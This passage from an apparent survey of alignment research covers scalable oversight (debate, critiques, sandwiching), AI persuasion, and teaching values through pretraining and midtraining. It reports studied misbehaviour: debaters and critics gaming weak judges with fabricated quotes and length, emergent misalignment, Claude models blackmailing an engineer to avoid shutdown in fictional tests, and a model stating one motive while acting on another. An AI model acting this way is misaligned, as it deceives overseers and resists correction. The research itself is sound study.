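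Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes would help, because at least some might have found the right property. They took weighted votes among 128 or 256 probes, setting the weights by each probe's agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy task. One type of combination was the only method that avoided sorting the politicians' statements by political leaning, but it failed on the online comments. No combination did well on all three tests.

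### When nobody can see the failure

As in the weak-to-strong experiments, Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the correct answers. They also used those answers to help the unsupervised probes a little. A probe can sort statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, so they chose whichever way of labelling the groups scored better. Someone without the answers would need another way to tell which group is true.

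Developers can't detect this problem from the methods' own scores either. Labels that follow political leaning can be free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another, so ICM's formula may rate them as highly as true labels, or higher. Developers can test a method on questions with known answers, but methods that did well on plain arithmetic went wrong when the prompt included a professor's opinion. A good result on checkable questions therefore transfers to questions people can't check only if both have the same distractions, and people may not know what those distractions are.

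Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. If it raises no alarms, the systems may be obeying the law, or the method may have learned the wrong property, in which case the failure may go unnoticed until the consequences are impossible to miss. Planting a known distraction, as they did with the professor, can help expose a weak method in advance, but it can only rule out distractions somebody thought of.

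### Easy cases and coherence in teaching values

Easy moral cases may not prepare a student for hard ones. Easy and hard problems in mathematics follow the same rules, so a grader trained on easy problems can have some success on hard ones. But a moral case is often easy because only one consideration matters. Drechsler and Plump's program ranked protecting life above telling the truth, but a thousand cases of lying for profit, in which nobody's life is at risk, would fit the opposite ranking just as well. To teach the ranking, somebody has to label cases where the two conflict, and people disagree about those cases. Professional judgement presents a similar problem, because a case that every doctor would treat the same way gives a student little practice in weighing risks.

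Coherence has a different problem with values, because two people can each reach a consistent view and still disagree. Qiu and colleagues compare coherence to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two agree. A model that searches for coherent labels will probably settle on whichever outlook its pretraining made most prominent. It would then miss the priorities of an unusual community, just as it would miss a reader's love of poems about the sun, and it may label a disputed political position as fact.

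Under Wen and colleagues' proposal, people write the principles, the model labels which replies follow them, and people check that it interprets the principles as intended. This would save people a lot of labelling. But checking matters most in hard cases, where people need help to judge what the model has done.

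## Helping people judge work they could not do

Suppose a company asks a model for an accounting system and receives a million lines of code. The program passes its tests but may contain a flaw that lets outsiders read the accounts. A reviewer who reads a thousand lines a day would need about four years of working days to finish, and might not recognise the flaw when they reached it. Weak-to-strong training accepts such a reviewer's poor judgements and relies on the student to correct them. Scalable oversight tries to improve the judgements by helping people or weaker models assess work they could not assess unaided.

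The term first had a narrower meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, introduced it for work that people could judge but didn't have time to judge often, so a machine had to learn from few judgements. It now also covers work that people can't judge even with more time.

### Splitting, criticising and debating

Task decomposition divides a judgement too large for a person into smaller ones that a person can make. To find out whether an accounting system protects passwords, a reviewer might ask where it stores them, which other parts of the program can read that file, and whether the encryption is correct. Each question can be divided again until somebody can answer it from a page of code. Other people or models answer the small questions, and the reviewer combines the answers. This works only if the large judgement follows from the small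 ones. For example, one part of a program may check a user's identity only at login while another keeps every login open for a year, which is dangerous even if each part looks reasonable alone.

Critiques can help people judge a task without splitting it into parts. A second model, or another copy of the first, looks for mistakes and reports them, such as a line of code that accepts an expired password. The reviewer can then check that one claim instead of searching a million lines, which helps when checking a mistake is easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which critiques by models helped people find flaws in summaries and in code. The models also reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

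Debate gives the critic an opponent. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, and it runs as follows:

1. One model defends an answer, such as that the program is safe, and another model defends a different one.
2. They take turns to present arguments and attack each other's.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either model, picks the winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives the reward, so both models learn to argue in ways that win.

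Suppose the first model claims that the program checks every password. Its opponent can win by naming one case where it doesn't, and the judge need only read those few lines. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones against a capable opponent. Theorists have already found a difficulty they call obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate, so a debater might win with a wrong one.

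### Testing the help on questions with known answers

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test methods for helping people judge work they could not do. It uses a model that knows more than one group of people and less than another. For example, people with no medical training work with the model on medical questions, and doctors who take no part in that work supply the answers for scoring. If the non-experts come close to the doctors' answers, the same kind of help might work on questions that are too hard for doctors.

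In an encouraging early test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could question a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone, both on exam questions in many subjects and on questions about long texts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it stops helping when the model knows everything the person knows.

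Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that most people could not answer from their own knowledge. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the chatbot was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. They scored 55% without help and 71% after talking to the chatbot, but would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers.

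Half of the participants had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. They did no better overall, but they were right more often on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, which are the ones oversight is meant for. The result comes from an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned, so it needs repeating.

A second experiment gave people more time. 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, which were again right three times in four, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its reasoning. For a Lojban translation, the first question on the list was about the exact meaning of a single word. This simple form of decomposition did not help. The group with the lists averaged 73%, and the group without them averaged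 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the smaller questions would have helped a non-expert.

Both groups also grew more confident in GPT-4's answer as they did their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for existing beliefs. GPT-4's wrong answers contained many true statements, and people may have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that a reviewer should investigate before reading the model's answer.

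The researchers then automated the splitting. A model broke answers down into single facts, a program searched the web for support for each fact, and the model combined the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. Both tests split the work only once and used short questions, so they are weak evidence of how well splitting would work on a million lines of code. But they show that listing the correct parts of a wrong answer can make it look better.

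### Debates before human judges

In the 2024 experiments, debate helped most when the judge could not see the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the debaters could quote but the judge could not read. Weaker judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges also did better when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. Later that year, a team led by Zachary Kenton tried debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, with weaker models as judges. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge missing evidence, rather than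 from better reasoning about shared evidence.

Human judges also bring their own beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single consultant. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with them.

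In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

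| Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one statement | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, majority vote of a small group | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, vote weighted by the judges' confidence | 46% | 65% |

The gains from debate are probably not due to chance, but they are smaller than they look. Going by the figures for single judges, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, while guessing would have given 46. The judges who heard a single consultant started ten percentage points higher, and the nine-point difference between the two groups at the end could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

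Voting helped judges more than discussion did. When judges discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. More confident judges were also right more often. When Carro and colleagues pooled the single judges with those who later took part in discussions, 61% were right after the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but this group made up only about a quarter of the judges.

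A harder test of an oversight method is whether human judges using it do better than people who simply accept the answer a model thinks is right, as they can in ordinary use. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which any method had done so with human judges and a modern model. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not make this comparison, because they assigned their consultant the false statement as often as the true one. Their data suggest that simple acceptance would be hard to beat, since Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, picked the true statement 85% of the time without hearing any debate. Accepting its answers would have been more accurate than relying on any group of human judges, but it would also have meant trusting a model whose work nobody had checked.

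### Debates before weaker models

People are slow and expensive, so developers would like a trusted weaker model to judge in their place. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help such judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and it lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Adding copies of the same model to form a panel did not help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion made them less accurate, mainly because panels with a majority for the correct answer switched to the wrong one.

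Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Neither the solver nor the critic had to argue for a position it considered false. The researchers compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed, using a score that penalises approving every solution. The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points with three of five pairs of models, although a simpler prompt halved the gain for one pair. It made no measurable difference with the other two pairs.

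In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by running through the example that supposedly broke the program. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic, summarising the disagreement instead of settling it. Five pairs can't establish a general rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones. But a developer can test for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

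Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt, so in this setting a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of a debate while using fewer resources.

### When the judge is easier to persuade than to inform

All these methods end with a judge who finds one side more convincing, and AI systems have become very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses for success.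 The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They replied almost at once with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when a persuader gave them false information.

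This is a serious problem for oversight. A model that learns from human verdicts could learn to overwhelm the judge with claims, and the judge would feel well informed. The effect on opinions had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again months later, but that doesn't help if the verdict has already been used to train the model.

Defenders of debate can reply that these persuaders had no opponent. If one side makes 40 claims, the other can point out the false one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent is enough. Models debated who committed the crime in short detective stories, and 369 people judged one debate each. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated reminders of its opening account.

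The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14. They worked whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single trick had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure is less typical of ordinary debates, but a model trained to win would select its arguments in much the same way. In a real debate, both sides could use tricks, and these might partly cancel out. The outcome would then depend on which side used them better, unless arguing for the truth gave one side a further advantage.

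The fullest answer from debate researchers is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which the models did train to win. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. One copy of the model, the solver, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge then voted eight times on whether to accept it. Six votes for the solution, for example, earned the solver a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

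Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions contained remarks that imitated a judge or critic who had already approved the work. With a critic, both the judge and the solver stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed 45% of a small gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

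But the critic tried to fool the judge too. In early runs with no limit on length, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques above a set length of at most 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage, so the extra round that Elasky and colleagues found unnecessary was useful here. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them.

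Kenton and colleagues conclude that debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In a similar experiment the same year, another group found that solvers became more accurate while critics got better at deceiving the judge. The word limit fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found about volume, but some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. A careful judge can settle a dispute in mathematics by working through the steps, but this is seldom possible in policy or ethics.

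### Weak critics and strong learners

A teacher who can't pick the better of two answers may still make a useful comment. "You have forgotten one of the conditions" can help a student fix an answer even if the teacher doesn't know how to fix it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model can help a larger one in this way. The large model answered a question, the small one commented on the answer, and the large one revised it.

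A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, when it had help from a critic about a quarter of its size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it improved only from 50.5% to 52.0%. To test how much the quality of the critic's comments mattered, Jin and colleagues reused comments that had previously turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right.

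| Comments | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Misleading | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Helpful | 90.9% | 92.4% |

Misleading comments cancelled the whole benefit on the science questions, but on IFEval they were still much better than no comments. This is probably because any comment gives the model a chance to revise its answer. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a comment, so some of the gain they credit to the weak critic may come from revision alone.

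They then trained large models to do without the critic. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's input includes the critic's comment. For each token of the original answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, instead of making the student copy the revised answers. The updated model then writes new answers for the critic to comment on.

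The 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. A smaller student's score on science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, but fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

Training also relied on an answer key, because Jin and colleagues kept out misleading comments by training only on those that were relevant and had led to a correct revised answer. Their method thus needs a weaker critic than debate does, but it depends on somebody being able to tell good advice from bad, which is the original problem when a student works beyond its teachers' knowledge.

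### When the teacher learns from the student

Teachers can also try to catch up. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, discovered ideas that human players had not. In a study published in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to such ideas, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated each idea, together with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often in new positions. Four players are too few to show how much others would benefit, or how much of the improvement came from practice with this kind of puzzle. But the study suggests that experts can learn some superhuman knowledge once somebody has extracted it.

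Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a similar lesson on a larger scale. They invited 43 of their elite debaters back for two four-hour sessions with the AI system that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5, and the AI system stayed about four points ahead.

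The two cases probably differ because of what the student was better at. A grandmaster who understands a new idea has time to apply it during a game. The debaters could see exactly how the AI system was winning, but coaching can't enable a person to write 300 words in a second. A reviewer facing a million lines of code is in both positions, because they could learn to recognise an unfamiliar kind of flaw from the model that discovered it but would still have to find it at human reading speed.

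## Teaching values early: whether an upbringing lasts

A teacher who can't check everything a student does has to trust the student to want the right things. Parents face this when a child leaves home, and they hope their early teaching will last. Some researchers want to raise language models similarly, by teaching values before or alongside skills. Experiments since 2023 show that early lessons can change how a model behaves, but whether the change survives later training is much less certain.

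### Raising a model instead of correcting it

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for such an upbringing in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They argue that values added only after pretraining, as is usual, stay superficial, so a clever prompt can bypass them and even well-intentioned fine-tuning can damage them.

They would rewrite the pretraining text so that a single character, an "I", experiences all of it. Ordinary pretraining text comes from a vast number of authors, and the right prompt can make a model imitate any of them. In the rewritten text, the "I" might say that it is reading *Moby Dick* today before the novel begins. It would learn facts through experience. For example, it would hear about forests from a kind grandfather, who also explains why people should look after them, rather than read an encyclopedia entry on forestry. It would learn trust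 and reciprocity from conversations it has as a student, friend or relative, although the model would only be predicting a script.

The lessons would also start with simple definitions of honesty, move on to historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. All the text would reflect the chosen values from the first token. Aydin and colleagues expect the values to last because the model's knowledge, skills and values would all be tied to the same "I", which might make it hard for the model to use its skills against its values. An experiment could test this by training away the values of a model raised this way and measuring whether it also lost ability. They report no experiment, and the evidence on ordered lessons for skills only modestly supports their scheme.

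Their plan for producing the text limits what the method could achieve by itself. Nobody can rewrite trillions of words by hand, so an existing model would do it in a setting where no user tries to mislead it. The model would gradually pass on all its knowledge and skills, along with its values, which should take a firmer hold in the student. But a student that gets all its lessons from this teacher has no obvious way to surpass it. To do so, the student would need further training, such as reinforcement learning with a verifier, and its values would have to survive that training.

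Other proposals, many posted on online forums by independent researchers, add a human mentor. Typically, the model judges a few moral cases and explains its judgements. The mentor clears up misunderstandings and moves on to harder cases only when the judgements are consistent. Nobody seems to have tested such a scheme on a language model. It also depends on a mentor who understands the hardest cases at least as well as the model does.

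### Stories about well-behaved machines

In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested a simple way to teach preferences during pretraining. An automatic scorer marked passages of the training text as acceptable or unacceptable, for example for offensive language or personal details. The models trained on both kinds, and the researchers then prompted them to produce the acceptable kind. This reduced unwanted output up to tenfold and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by corrective fine-tuning. But the models were small, and avoiding offensive text takes far less judgement than behaving well.

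Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied what models learn from text about AI. Much of that text describes machines that deceive or overpower people, and a model that has to act as an AI assistant might imitate them. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, a program removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the total. The other two trained on ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of invented news articles, lectures, stories and similar documents in which an AI either gives in to a temptation or resists it.

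The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own aims instead of its developers'. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Questions covered by the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
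| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The good examples often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas a model that has read almost nothing about AI has little to draw on in these situations. The researchers generated an average of 2,815 good examples for each covered question, so the 9% may partly reflect familiarity with those questions. The 6% on the other questions is better evidence, though those questions have the same two-choice format. The test also measures which action a model picks in a briefly described situation, and a model may behave differently when it can take the action.

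The difference survived fine-tuning and training on preferences. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Further training on 730 million tokens of benign material, consisting of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, left the rates roughly unchanged. The good examples lowered average scores on tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

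The timing of the good examples mattered less than Aydin and colleagues would expect. Tice and colleagues tried adding them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, using about a tenth as many tokens of them. After fine-tuning, this model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout. Most of the benefit therefore came from including the examples at some point before fine-tuning. Developers can add a short stage of this kind, called alignment midtraining, to an existing model instead of starting again.

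One reason to teach values before fine-tuning is that it can change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a description of how they should behave, then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents discussed different descriptions. Good actions are usually compatible with several motives, and the documents can make the model more likely to learn a particular one.

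### What a few contrary examples can undo

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers containing undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should rule over people, in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team named this effect emergent misalignment. It suggests that a short, narrow lesson late in training can spoil a model's behavior in general.

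Later studies disagree about how serious the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both among the largest. Stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct affected models almost at once, but much of this depended on the length of the answers. With lengths evened out, the models could go bad, recover and go bad again. The tests may therefore partly measure how closely a model copies the style of its most recent training examples.

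Tice and colleagues tried using good examples in pretraining to protect against this, but report that it did not work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all four of their models showed the effect after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later examples can override a taught motive. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter tells the clerk to choose among qualified crews by fairness rules, starting with whichever has had the fewest voyages that year, and never mentions price. A clerk who cares about profit would simply take the cheapest crew. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

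1. A model with 110 billion parameters read 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter.
2. After general training as an assistant, it trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price favour the same crew.
3. It then made assignments in which they favour different crews.

The model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones in which the clerk takes the cheaper crew against the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model that had read about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

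The 164 assignments were only 2% of the total, but they were the only examples in this stage that showed which motive should win, so the model had some reason to follow them. The other 98% fitted both motives. More worryingly, the change didn't show in conversation, so a teacher who only asked the model about its values would have missed it. Its answers still showed knowledge of the charter, and they stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the answers of the version that acted on that preference.

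Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach behavior that later demonstrations don't cover, which matters most when the student works beyond its teachers' knowledge. They gave the model correct demonstrations of five of the charter's seven clauses and covered the other two only in the documents. The 110-billion-parameter model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

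Most of these results come from single training runs. The charter may also be harder to teach than ordinary morality, because human writing gives many reasons to be honest, while nothing in a model's earlier training data favours crews with fewer voyages. The experiment shows how little effect documents can have when almost nothing else in the model's training supports them.

### How Anthropic brings up Claude

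In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document about the values and character it wants the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) expresses the hope that the people who create powerful AI can help it "embody the best in humanity". An earlier version relied more on explicit principles and less on judging situations, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anthropic says in its announcement of the new version that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and that explaining the reasons for each value makes good values more likely to develop.

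Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who helped to write the document, has compared the task with raising a very gifted child. The comparison explains the document's emphasis on reasons, because a child who is cleverer than their parents will soon find cases where a rule makes no sense and will need to know what it was for. Askell told Axios that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for a person, as long as it isn't harsh. A rule that only requires honesty doesn't make that distinction.

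*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic turns such ideas into training. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened mainly because nearly all the training about harm consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the tests the model worked alone with email and other tools. The model seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In one test, it behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

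The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Bad behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the best earlier set, although the conversations looked much less like the tests. The model trained on them also behaved better in a broader set of checks.

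In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed an AI handling difficult everyday conversations well, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. Kutasov and colleagues think this portrayal of good mental health may have helped, but acknowledge that any stories about a kind AI might work as well.

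These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the company acknowledges that the tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. After the training, the model also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, which suggests that it had partly learned the values as facts about a character.

### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, set out the main objection to raising machines in his 2008 essay "Detached Lever Fallacy". The name comes from a science-fiction plot in which a captain takes a control lever from an alien ship back to his own, which then gains the alien ship's powers. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky argues that a loving upbringing likewise works on children because evolution gave human brains the machinery to respond to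 it, and that an AI would lack this machinery unless somebody built it.

He adds that a response to circumstances usually takes more machinery than a fixed trait. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to detect the cold and trigger fur growth in response. Likewise, a mind that becomes kind when others treat it kindly is more complicated than one that is simply kind. An upbringing therefore doesn't save developers the work of designing a mind with good values.

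The essay predates modern language models, whose training supplies an answer that Yudkowsky's readers could not have tested at the time. To predict human writing, a model must learn a great deal about how people respond to kindness, cruelty and good advice. Developers may therefore be able to use the machinery that evolution built in people, as human writing records it. Kutasov and colleagues rely on this when they write stories about mental health, reasoning that human psychology strongly informs what models know about characters.

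Emergent misalignment supports the reply. Flawed code doesn't logically imply contempt for people, so if learning to write it makes a model generally malicious, the model probably already associated the two. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found something similar with good conduct. When they rewarded a model for honesty, caution and other good traits only in conversations about health, it also became less prone to deception and cheating in other fields.

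But a model can learn how people respond to kindness without responding that way itself. The clerk praised the charter but took the cheapest crew, so it had learned what a good clerk says without keeping the motive. Human writing also describes people who had kind parents and turned out cruel, and fictional machines that turned on their makers. Pretraining therefore supplies many possible responses, and developers still have to select the right one and keep it in place. The reply is weakest for abilities that a model acquires without human text. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned through self-play, which gave it no reason to develop human responses.

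### Parents who are weaker than the child

Upbringing also has a different purpose from most training. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that in raising children, people have always had to create intelligent, independent beings who share their values. Good carers pass on what earlier generations valued, but they also give children a safe place to experiment and let them change or even reject those values. Each generation meets new circumstances, and values that never changed would eventually stop fitting them.

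Gopnik distinguishes care from a bargain between equals. A father who looks after a baby gets nothing in return, but extends his own interests to include the child's. She expects that if truly autonomous machines ever appear, people will have to care for them and help them form their own goals, instead of merely getting them to carry out human ones.

Most developers would find this alarming, because they are trying to prevent a model from rejecting its teachers' values. Human societies can tolerate children who reject their parents' values partly because each child is one person among many with similar powers. But a company may run very many copies of one model, and if the model is also more capable than the people around it, nobody may be able to correct a bad choice. Still, Gopnik has identified a real difficulty, because a student that can never depart from people's values will share their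 moral mistakes, just as a student that copies faulty labels repeats the errors in them.

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested reversing the roles, with AI as the parent and people as the child. He said that a baby's control over its mother is the one familiar case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care for people even after it became much more capable than they are. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

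Hinton's picture, with AI as the mother and people as the baby, fits a superhuman student better than the usual one, because people would be the weaker party. But Yudkowsky's objection applies fully. Evolution shaped a mother's care over a very long time, so it exists before the baby arrives and the baby does not have to teach it. Developers would have to instil that care in an AI before training makes the model more capable than they are, while they could still judge whether they had succeeded.

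### After reinforcement learning

The most direct test of whether taught values survive capability training is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, and his colleagues started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had generated about AI behaving well, another on the same number about AI behaving badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, without any safety training that might have blurred the comparison.

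Afterwards the models still differed in the expected order on the two-choice questions, though by less than in the original study. On most of the seven conversational tests, the models trained on documents about good AI and bad AI behaved similarly. The good-AI model did better on a blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The three models did not differ significantly on average in tests where they acted on their own, such as tests of whether they would cheat on impossible programming tasks or secretly break rules.

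The models' behaviour improved on nearly all the conversational tests as reinforcement learning went on, but the difference between a good and a bad upbringing largely disappeared. Both models trained on stories about AI also did at least as well in conversation as the one that was not, so the subject of the stories may have helped more than their moral. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary, and the amount of text, about 340 million tokens, may have been too small.

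Kutasov and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a different kind of reinforcement learning. Throughout the training, small Claude models that had studied the constitution kept their advantage over a model that had only the reinforcement learning. But the training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the earlier lessons. The researchers do not claim their methods would keep a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating.

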